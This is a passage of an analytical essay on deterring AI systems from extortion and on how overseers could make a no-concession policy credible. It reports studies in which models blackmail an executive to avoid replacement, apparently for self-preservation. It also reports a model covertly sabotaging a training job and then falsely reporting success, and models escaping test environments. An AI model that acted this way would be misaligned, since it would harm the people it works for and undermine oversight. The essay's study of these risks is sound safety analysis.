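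Arresting kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduced kidnappings more reliably than any policy on concessions. Overseers can similarly retrain or shut down an AI system that runs on computers they control, but they have no comparable measure against an unknown person who is using the system to make threats.

The lesson about backups applies most directly to AI. Backups let ransomware victims refuse more often without having to become braver. Similarly, a hospital that already has a second scheduling system can let the developer shut down the first, whatever the first one threatens.

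Publicity would probably matter less to an AI system making threats than to terrorists. Hostage-takers gain from publicity even when the government concedes nothing, but a public threat from an AI that wants to keep running would give its developer another reason to shut it down. A human opponent of the developer might welcome the attention.

Conceding to an AI system could be more dangerous than paying a ransom to terrorists. The size of a ransom limits how many weapons they can buy with it, and a government can at least estimate that number. An AI system that extorts broader access to a company's computers may find new secrets there, and it could use each one to make another demand.

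## Whether AI systems would be deterred by an overseer's refusal

An overseer's policy of refusal can deter an AI system from making threats only if the policy reaches the system and changes its behavior. The system might predict a refusal and try something else. Its developer might have trained it in settings where threats were never rewarded, so it never learned to make them. Or it might have learned from published text that overseers don't give in. But if a system makes threats because it is imitating AI characters in stories, the overseer's policy may not matter.

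Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI systems make fewer threats when told about a no-concession policy. The evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

### What the blackmail tests measured

In the 2025 study that produced the threat over the affair, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main version, each model was assigned the goal of serving American interests and learned that a system with opposite goals was about to replace it. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and the replacement shared its priorities. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

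| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement has opposite goals | Blackmail rate, replacement has the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. So the models made threats when they had something to gain, as an extortioner would. Deterrence also requires them to care whether a threat will work, but the study didn't vary the threat's chance of success. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed, so a threat may have looked like the only option that could work.

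Some of the models did write about that chance. Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed the pros and cons of five options. It wrote that threatening the executive could stop the shutdown but might backfire and would leave evidence, while a polite request to talk was unlikely to succeed. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair risky and unethical, but possibly the most effective way to get his attention.

However, a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in four open models. They took reasoning that had led to blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and let the model continue from there 100 times. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the outcome, while removing sentences in which the model formed its plan had more. They concluded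 that the decision came from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it, and that the talk of survival was mostly rationalization.

That is mildly encouraging for a policy of refusal, because such a policy directly affects whether the leverage is useful. But the same researchers found that inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning worked much better when the model had generated them itself at that point, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. A statement that the overseer will refuse may therefore have little effect unless the model makes it part of its own plan.

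The test results also depend on whether the model treats the scenario as real. In 500 trials, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. It called the situation real in about a fifth of the trials and a test in about two-thirds, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if every trial without a verdict involved blackmail, the overall rate was only about 30%, far below the usual rate. Raising the question seems to have prevented a lot of blackmail. An announcement that the overseer never gives in could have the same effect by making the scenario look like a test, which would not be evidence of deterrence.

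### Threats that follow a story

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved this way, including whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause was instead a gap in the training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included almost nothing about acting independently with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text used in its initial training. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

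Two of their results support this. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer acting in its usual character. And training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehavior in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

If a model is only continuing a story, the threat's chance of working may not affect whether the model makes it. A memo saying that the executive never yields to blackmail could even make blackmail more likely by adding to the drama. Anthropic has suggested that its scenario might have a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because details in a story are usually there for a reason.

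Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in February 2026, wrote that this distinction doesn't matter to the victim, any more than it matters whether a burglar is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. He is right about the harm, but the distinction matters for deterrence, because an AI that is acting out extortion may not check whether its target would give in.

Imitating a blackmailer can also involve calculation. Blackmailers in fiction often choose their victims carefully, and a model playing a careful blackmailer might drop a threat that the character would see was useless. A policy of refusal could therefore have some effect even if the behavior came from stories. The blackmail tests can't show whether a cornered model is imitating a story or calculating, because both lead to the same threat.

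### Models that no longer make the threat

Newer Claude models mostly don't blackmail anyone in these tests. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that this has been true since Claude Haiku 4.5. The results for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less impressive than they look, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests without such training, as Sonnet 4.5 did with it, but that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

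Training an experimental model on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma also helped. Averaged across three tests, including the blackmail test, this method worked as well as training on imitations of the tests and used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

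None of this relied on deterrence. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model trained on the advice conversations. The model rejects blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and decides that the company is entitled to replace it. Its reasoning includes nothing about whether the executive would give in. An overseer doesn't need a policy of refusal to restrain a system with these values, so the policy matters mainly for systems whose training has failed in some way, and for people who use AI to make threats.

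Anthropic's documentation for later models shows no obvious reversal of this progress. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 did at least as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of agentic safety, which cover areas such as malicious use and resistance to hidden instructions. We can't tell from good scores on such tests how a model would respond to an overseer who refuses to give in to threats. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in untested situations.

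### Forecasting the overseer's response

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* comes closest to testing deterrence. It used the blackmail scenario but told three models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, how likely an audit was, varying the stated probability from zero to 95%. As that probability rose, harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models discussed the probability more in their reasoning.

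In the extortioner's inequality, an audit mainly raises the expected loss from making the threat, whereas a refusal lowers the chance that the threat succeeds. Both deter a model only if it considers what will happen after it sends the message. The gradual decline is good evidence that the models did consider this, since a mere reminder that blackmail is wrong should have worked about equally well at every probability.

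Not every bad consequence changed the models' behavior. Telling them that the engineering team would be laid off, or that other copies of the AI would be deactivated, had no consistent effect, even though they generally acknowledged those consequences. A message that an audit is likely may also suggest that the scenario is a test. To check whether this explained the effect, the researchers told the models outright that they were being evaluated. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did when told that an audit was highly likely, but Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. Suspicion of a test is therefore a poor explanation of the effect, at least for Opus 4.

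Expecting overseers to stand firm can also lead a system to choose a different kind of harm. Lynch and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory that planned to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini's earlier objections had failed, and the project leader had restricted its right to post about the matter. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the staff would notice and probably restart it. It concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced a file so that the training would run without removing anything, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked specific questions about the changes.

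Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, although many of them interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce such failures, and Gemini often wrote that it might be in a test, so these rates don't predict what would happen in a real laboratory. But Gemini did correctly predict its overseers' response and act on that prediction. Deterrence requires a model to do both, although the result here was bad.

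Unlike sabotage and most other hostile acts, extortion requires a system to reveal itself and get a person to agree to its demand. A policy of refusal makes extortion less attractive but doesn't make sabotage any harder, so an institution that adopts one should expect some systems to switch to sabotage. Gemini's confession suggests the easy precaution of asking a system direct questions about its work before relying on it.

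### How models reason about another player's choice

Researchers have also studied how language models reason when another player's choice is linked to their own, as in Newcomb's problem and the blackmail puzzles. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues established earlier that more capable models tend to be more favorable to evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic found the same tendency when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

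Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar its opponent was to itself, from 0% to 100%. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) should ignore this figure. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) should cooperate if the opponent is similar enough.

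Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that the opponent was a separate decision maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

Many of the models treated the similarity figure as the chance that the opponent would make the same choice. They then had to assume what the opponent would do otherwise, and this assumption can change the answer. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If an opponent who isn't matching the model's choice always defects, the model should cooperate whenever the similarity is above 33%. If such an opponent does the opposite of whatever the model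 does, the similarity has to be above 71%. Most models assumed the opponent would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did.

One stated fact about the other player can completely change what a model does, and an overseer's announced policy of refusal would rely on the same effect. But the effect was unreliable, since one model ignored the figure and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to figures that were random noise. A model that believes whatever the prompt says about the other side could be deterred by an empty announcement, and just as easily encouraged by a false report that the overseer has given in before.

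The trend toward EDT matters less for deterrence than for how a system responds when it is the target of extortion. Under both EDT and CDT, a system that is certain the overseer will refuse gains no concession by threatening him. But an EDT agent pays in response to the termite letter and a CDT agent doesn't, so more capable models might be easier to exploit in that way if they act on the views they express.

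The trend could matter more where an institution lets one AI model review requests from another. A model that regards the reviewer as a near copy of itself might predict the reviewer's answer from what it would do in the same position. Kundu and colleagues found that models tend to judge one another to be highly similar after reading each other's reasoning. A model disposed to give in to threats might therefore expect the reviewer to give in too.

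### Training in which threats never pay

A system could avoid making threats without forecasting anything if its training had discouraged them. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. If simulated overseers never gave in to threats, and the model scored better by accepting their decision or objecting openly, threats should become rare. The real overseer's policy would then affect the system's behavior because developers had built that policy into the training.

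Reinforcement learning can discourage a threat only if the model makes one during training and scores worse than it would have otherwise. Leaving threats unrewarded isn't enough. Kutasov and colleagues found no sign that Claude 4's training had rewarded blackmail, but the model blackmailed people anyway. The simulated overseers would also have to refuse consistently. If the model loses as little from a failed threat as the extortioner did in the earlier table, threats would be worthwhile even if overseers gave in only one time in twenty.

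Lessons learned this way may also not apply to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, its misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples included the AI's ethical reasons for declining. By analogy, a model that has only seen threats fail in simulated offices might still try one in a hospital. Explaining why overseers refuse might help the model apply the lesson more widely, but nobody appears to have tried this.

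### What models read about overseers

Models also learn about overseers from their training text. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned facts about Claude's constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. They suggest this is because models are used to absorbing facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach them how to behave. Documents that describe overseers refusing to give in to threats could plausibly teach a model to expect refusal. The study's documents described how an AI should behave, so it didn't test this.

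A model might also be able to recite an institution's policy and still threaten its staff. Similarly, after the training, models still gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the models themselves think.

Shambaugh tried to reach future models in this way, writing his reply to the agent in the project's discussion thread mainly for other AI agents that would read it later. But his blog, where he gave a full account of the attack, blocked AI agents, and he couldn't work out how to turn this off. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations from him that an AI had made up. Shambaugh guesses that the AI invented them because it couldn't open his page. An institution that wants models to know its policy likewise risks that they never see the original and that they learn a false version from somebody else.

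It is also unclear what a model would learn from the incident. The maintainers never accepted the agent's code, and later decided that the improvement wasn't worth accepting from anyone. The agent apologized. But about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. A model could conclude that attacking a maintainer fails, or that it wins a lot of sympathy.

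The agent may not have considered whether Shambaugh would yield. The passages he quotes present its post as a stand against discrimination and don't estimate how likely he was to change his mind. The operator shared the agent's instruction file, which included "Don't stand down" and directions to push back when necessary. The operator also reports telling it to answer comments without asking. The agent could edit the file, and Shambaugh thinks it probably wrote some of the instructions itself. If an agent has instructions never to back down, learning that its opponent will keep refusing is unlikely to deter it.

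### An experiment on refusal

A direct test would be fairly easy to run because Anthropic has published the code for its blackmail scenario. Researchers could change only what the emails say about the executive and compare how often the model threatens him. The table lists the expected results for a system that forecasts his response, one that is continuing a story, and one that behaves better whenever the emails mention threats, perhaps because it then suspects a test.

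| What the emails say | A system that forecasts | A system continuing a story | A system that reacts to any mention of threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive has never given in to a threat | Fewer threats | No change | Fewer threats |
| The executive gave in to a threat last year | More threats | No change | Fewer threats |
| Nobody can cancel the shutdown | Fewer threats | No change | No change |

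The test needs the email about an executive who gave in, because without it researchers could conclude that the AI was deterred when it only suspected a test. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which concerns threats against AI agents, takes a similar precaution by making some threats more aggressive in tone without making them more credible or severe. The emails in a test of refusal should likewise differ, as far as possible, only in what they report about the executive.

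The experiment needs a model that makes threats in only some runs, so that the rate can rise or fall. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs, which leaves little room for an increase, but Anthropic found that telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate to 37%, which would be a better starting point. With 100 runs per version, a fall from 37% to 17% would be clear. Distinguishing an overseer who never yields from one who yields one time in twenty would take far more runs, although the extortioner's inequality suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

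Researchers should also count what the model does instead of making threats. In one of Anthropic's runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but posed as an automated security system and wrote to the executive's wife about the affair, so that the crisis would distract him from the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee about the affair. If a policy of refusal led models to replace threats with acts like these, the blackmail rate would fall but the executive would be no better off. Giving the model an official way to object in half of the runs would show whether it takes a harmless alternative when it has one.

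Each run should also continue after the executive refuses. If the model sends the emails anyway, that would show that refusing can lead to harm even when the model gains nothing by carrying out its threat.

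## How an oversight institution could make its refusal believable

An institution can publish a no-concession policy, but a threat arrives in one employee's inbox, and he can decide alone whether anyone else sees it. As in Anthropic's test, the threatened harm would fall on him, but a concession would mainly harm his employer or the public. An extortioner will therefore care less about the institution's policy than about how the employee will respond.

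Suppose exposure would do the employee 100 units of harm, on the same arbitrary scale as before. The institution dismisses anyone who gives in, which would do him 150 units of harm, but it finds out only 40% of the time. Giving in then does him 60 units of harm on average, so he does better to break the rule and keep quiet. The chance of discovery may well be low, because the concession, unlike a ransom, need not involve a payment that somebody can trace. An engineer who cancels a shutdown, for example, can say he found a bug.

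With a penalty of 300, an employee who gave in would lose 120 on average, so one who did the sum would refuse. But a frightened employee might give in anyway, and the extortioner could then threaten to reveal the concession as well as the original secret. An employee who refused the next demand could lose 400, the original 100 plus the penalty. A harsh penalty therefore makes employees less likely to give in the first time, but more likely to give in again if they do.

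The institution could reduce the harm instead. If its help reduced the harm from exposure to 50, the threatened employee would refuse even with the original penalty. Without such help, some employees will break the rule in secret, and extortioners who expect that will keep sending threats.

### Binding the institution

Several devices could make a refusal more credible. They bind different people, and somebody can undo most of them.

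| Device | What it binds | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the decision away from the person threatened | The employee, who can no longer grant the demand | Whoever controls the permissions |
| Requiring several people in different places | Each of them, unless the others agree | Enough of them acting together, or whoever appoints them |
| Protecting people who report threats | The employer, which has to share the harm | Managers who pay late or blame the victim |
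| Setting the response in advance | The system that made the threat | Whoever can restart it |
| Publishing the policy | The institution's reputation | Management, by changing the policy or hiding a concession |
| Prohibiting concessions by law | The institution and its officers | The legislature, or a prosecutor who declines to act |
| Preparing for the harm | Nobody, but the threat loses its force | Nobody, once a secret is out, though backups can lapse |

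An engineer whose account lacks permission to cancel a shutdown has the same protection as Yale's instructors, who could not change a recorded grade. But sometimes a shutdown should be canceled, for instance when a warning that it would disrupt a hospital turns out to be true. The institution therefore has to let someone cancel it, and the extortioner can threaten that person instead, or the administrator who could restore the engineer's permission. Removing the engineer's permission is still worthwhile if the new target is harder to frighten or reach.

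Requiring several people to agree sharply reduces an extortioner's chance of success. The extortioner in the earlier table needed about a 4.8% chance of getting what he wanted for a threat to be worthwhile. If one employee can decide alone and has a 20% chance of giving in, threatening him is clearly worthwhile. If two such employees must both agree, and they decide independently, the chance falls to 4%, which is slightly too low, and with three it is under 1%.

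The approvers may not decide independently, though. Colleagues may share a secret, or one of them may persuade the other. If any two people out of ten can approve a request, an extortioner who knows the two weakest will threaten only them. Choosing people in different cities, with different managers, makes it harder to find out who is weak and to put pressure on everyone at once.

The rule must also apply to the right decision. If two people have to approve a shutdown, an extortioner can prevent it by frighten­ing only one of them. Any single overseer should therefore be able to pause a system, but resuming it should require several overseers to agree. An auditor is harder to protect in this way, because the extortioner may want her to leave a finding out of her report. An institution could fix the list of checks beforehand and require a second auditor to sign for any that are left out.

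Protected reporting most directly addresses the employee's isolation. An employer could promise anyone who reports a threat a lawyer, paid leave, personal security and continued employment, and let them report to a small team outside their chain of management. The employer should compensate employees for harm from refusing but never reimburse a concession, because that would insure them for giving in.

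An employer can't repair a marriage damaged by exposure, and it can't promise to forgive every secret. If the engineer has falsified a safety test, the most it can offer is a lighter penalty for coming forward before he concedes anything. An amnesty for people who concede and then report it within a day would also help, because the extortioner couldn't use the concession itself as a second threat. The amnesty makes a first concession slightly less risky for the engineer, but it probably does more good than harm. The arrangement depends on how the employer treats the first person who uses it, because if the company finds a pretext to dismiss him, his colleagues won't report the next threat.

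If the response to a threat is preset, nobody has to be brave when the threat comes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has built preset responses for a different purpose. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, if one of its most capable research models reaches the internet, a monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. The company can also stop such a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if the system that halts it becomes unavailable, so a model gains nothing by disabling the controls. A developer could make a threat against staff another trigger for a pause, and require that someone other than the target lift it.

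An automatic pause fails when somebody wants the system to stop. A competitor could trigger the pause by forging a threat in the system's name. If the system schedules a hospital's operations, pausing it would do harm. A pause also would not stop a program that the system has already left on someone else's computer.

An overseer who would give in tomorrow can still announce that he never gives in, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. Publishing a policy of refusal works only if other people can learn of a concession. An institution could publish regular counts of the threats it received and the concessions it made, signed by a named officer. A concession would then stay hidden only if that officer lied repeatedly or did not know about it.

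A law against concessions, like bans on ransom payments, gives a frightened executive a good excuse for refusing. It is harder to enforce when the concession is a cancelled shutdown or a relaxed restriction than when it is a payment. Prosecutors would need a record of who made each decision and why, so the law would have to require one.

Preparing for threats can be the most reliable protection, even though it doesn't commit anyone to refusing. If the engineer has already told his wife about the affair, the extortioner can't threaten to tell her, and the engineer can't make it secret again by changing his mind. The institution can keep backups and report its own wrongdoing before anyone else can threaten to. But it can't prepare for secrets it doesn't know about, and a file of everything staff have confessed would be very valuable to an extortioner. Employees should be able to get confidential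 advice without the institution keeping such a file.

### What laws and developers' rules already cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power. All three use the word "extortion" only in defining a catastrophic risk. In California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the definition includes the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a human did it. A single incident must also contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A threat to reveal an engineer's affair would fall far short of that threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence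 Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

None of the three laws appears to include a rule on how overseers should respond to threats. All three require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that openly threatens an engineer isn't deceiving him, so the developer might not have to report the threat unless it led to serious harm.

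The most useful provision requires large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company handles the risk of a model getting around oversight, so a no-concession rule would fit there. Including the rule would turn a voluntary policy into one that the state can enforce. The company could be fined for breaking the rule and could not lawfully mislead the public about whether it had kept it. California also protects certain employees who report that their employer has violated the law, which would include breaking its own framework.

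A rule against yielding to threats would be a weak commitment if a company only put it in its published framework. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and so can Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, had bet more than he stood to gain by breaking his word. The company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop the rule and give in to a threat weeks before telling the public.

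Incident reports would do little to build a developer's reputation either, because these laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

The protection for employees is also limited. California's provisions on frontier AI mainly cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Retaliation by the employer is illegal, but the employer has no duty to compensate someone an extortioner has ruined. New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois has stronger internal reporting duties than the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and is the only one to require independent audits.

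The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, could make a no-concession rule more believable. Each year an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will assess its internal controls and check whether it has complied with its framework duties. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result and must publish a redacted copy of the report. If the framework included the rule, an auditor could pick out cancelled shutdowns and ask who approved each one. But auditors are overseers too, and someone could threaten them to get a clean report.

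Few companies may fall under these laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large enough for the heavier duties. The number has probably grown since. A hospital that only uses an AI system would still not be covered, although an extortioner could threaten its staff into keeping the system running.

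OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and European rules, lists autonomous extortion among the risks of losing control of a model. It also describes an incident response plan, staff screening, and a requirement that more than one person approve access to unreleased model weights. These measures would help against an extortioner, particularly one who wanted the weights. But the framework has no rule for employees who are threatened and doesn't promise to support them. The measures that EconoTimes reports from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also concern containing and monitoring models. Staff can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and an internal advisory group settles disagreements. This is the closest thing to protected reporting in EconoTimes' account, but it does more to inform the public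 about the incident than to protect the victim.

OpenAI's framework also shows who could undo such a rule. Executives and several senior safety and legal officers can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Two boards or board committees see material changes "for oversight", but the framework doesn't specify whether either can block one. A no-concession rule would be more credible if changing it required a vote by directors whom an extortioner could not easily reach, and if changes took several months to take effect. The delay would prevent anyone from repealing the rule in response to a threat already made.

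### Developers' record on their commitments

AI systems and human extortioners can judge a developer's promise to refuse by how well it has kept other promises. In 2026, OpenAI showed some restraint to its own disadvantage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, when its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. EconoTimes adds that the company held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring increases computing needs by about 20%.

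These decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up speed and money for safety, but they are weaker evidence that it will follow a rule it has come to dislike. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting those rules at the same time. It may have had good reasons, and a rewrite can make rules stricter. But an outsider who sees a company revise its rules just as they are about to constrain it can't be sure that the company would keep a no-concession rule the first time it was seriously tested.

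Competition has already changed what developers promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI development, which makes the related point that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

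The same pressure could lead a company to give in to extortion if the extortioner demands something the company already half wants. Suppose he threatens an executive to make the company reduce its monitoring. Giving in would save a good deal of computing power and speed up the next release, and the executive could defend the decision to colleagues without mentioning the threat. This is a harder case than a ransom, which no company wants to pay. An institution could require extra approval for any decision that loosens a restriction, and ask everyone involved to declare whether anybody has threatened them.

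Shared rules would help, because no developer would then fall behind by refusing. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary industry standards, and that it will separately advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It had also argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards full safety cases. A court order would be harder to abandon than OpenAI's own framework, because OpenAI could not rewrite it. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments, and is seeking an order requiring safeguards.

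### Why an AI system should believe the announcement

An AI system has an additional reason to doubt what its overseers tell it. Developers control what it remembers and sees, and they routinely test its behavior in invented situations. A memo announcing that the company never gives in to threats could be part of such a test, as the emails about the affair were.

This doubt is a serious obstacle to making honest bargains with an AI, the subject of Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. An AI offered payment for revealing its real goals may suspect that it will never be paid. The essay considers some deception compatible with a good honesty policy, including false information about weapons, misleading details about security measures, and tests that seem to offer a chance to seize power. Open-ended experiments on how models behave in strange situations are harder to reconcile with such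 a policy, because a model that thinks anything could be an experiment has no reason to trust an offer.

Redwood Research suggests three remedies. Developers could avoid deceiving models in the kinds of situations where they may later want to make a genuine deal. They could choose a string of characters, commit to being honest whenever it is present, and filter it out of ordinary users' messages to the model. Or they could promise to compensate AI systems that suffer from having helped humans, especially if those systems were deceived.

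Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into a sample policy for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could place a statement between "honesty tags". The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a quarterly report. Employees could report violations without fear of retaliation. The company would also train new models on its internal discussions of the policy, without removing examples of violations. Forethought hopes that advanced models could tell these records from forgeries, or would think that nobody would bother to forge them.

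Both proposals are mainly about offers, and neither includes announcements of refusal among the statements that most need to be trustworthy. A developer could add these announcements, but it would then have to stop inventing false versions of its own policy for tests. It could still test how models treat a fictional company whose executives give in to extortion.

Suspicion of a test can also discourage threats. Suppose a system, like the extortioner in the table, needs about a 4.8% chance of success to make a threat worthwhile. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the situation is a test, where a threat would gain it nothing, and an 8% chance that the overseer will give in if the situation is real. The overall chance of success is 4%, so it makes no threat. If an honesty tag convinces it that the situation is real, the chance rises to 8%, and a threat becomes worthwhile unless the tagged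 announcement also makes it more confident that the overseer will refuse.

Saving the announcement for a crisis would therefore be a mistake. If the policy appears in training documents and in the standing instructions for every deployment, seeing it doesn't reveal whether a situation is real. Forethought's version of the honesty tag would allow developers to tag the policy even in tests, because it guarantees only the statement between the tags. Redwood Research's version guarantees everything developers tell the model while a particular string is present, so they could not use that string in an invented scenario. But Forethought wants companies to use its tags rarely.

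Even if a model trusts that the institution means what it announces, it also has to believe that frightened people will stick to the policy. A record of past refusals is better evidence of that than any tag, but an honest record may include concessions. An institution that has given in to two threats out of twenty would be publishing a 10% success rate for extortion, about twice what the extortioner in the table needs. It should publish the record anyway, because a model that discovers an omission will trust the rest less. It should also explain what it has changed, such as moving the power to cancel shutdowns to a group of people.

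Forethought's draft leaves out how the company could change the policy and which parts are firm commitments, though it recommends that any real policy include both. These are the most important parts of a no-concession policy, because a model that knows its developer can revise the policy overnight has little reason to rely on it, however honest the developer is today.

### Promises that an extortioner could exploit

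Some critics of this whole line of work worry that a habit of making credible promises to AI systems will give those systems a new way to manipulate people, that researchers will come to feel they owe an AI something, and that individual employees will start negotiating on their own.

The worry is at least partly well founded, because a tool that makes human promises more valuable to AI systems also makes them more worth extorting. Suppose an AI system demands a promise that nobody will ever retrain it. At present, it would gain little from extorting that promise because it would have little reason to believe it. If the company has a trusted honesty tag, the system can demand that the promise appear between the tags, which would give it more reason to believe the promise.

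Compensation could cause a similar problem. Redwood Research proposes paying AI systems partly in proportion to how much humans benefited from what they did. A system that gathered damaging secrets about its overseers and then didn't use them might claim to have benefited them greatly. Paying it would reward it for gathering leverage, much like paying a gang for protection. Compensation should therefore depend on how much better off humans are than they would have been if the system had never acquired the leverage.

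Defenders of bargaining with AI systems reply that a system with no legitimate way to get anything it wants is more likely to try something drastic. If it can object to its retraining and expect a fair hearing, or trade useful information for something harmless, it has less reason to threaten the engineer. This is plausible. Refusing extortion and bargaining honestly can also support each other, because a system has more to lose by turning to extortion when overseers reliably keep fair agreements. But this benefit depends on overseers keeping honest bargaining separate from extortion.

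A company could make its refusal believable by declaring in its honesty policy that no promise made in response to a threat is binding, just as courts refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. The administrators who control the tags should not be able to cancel shutdowns, or to issue promises while a threat is outstanding. An AI system might then suspect that the company will escape any inconvenient agreement by calling it extorted. To address that concern, the policy would need a written test for what counts as a threat, and someone outside the company would need to apply it.

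## What refusal costs and when an exception pays

An institution whose refusal is believable will still receive some threats, and it will have promised not to give in to them. Whether the policy is worth having depends on how much harm those threats do, compared with giving the extortioners what they wanted, and on whether the institution could make exceptions without inviting more threats.

### What the policy costs

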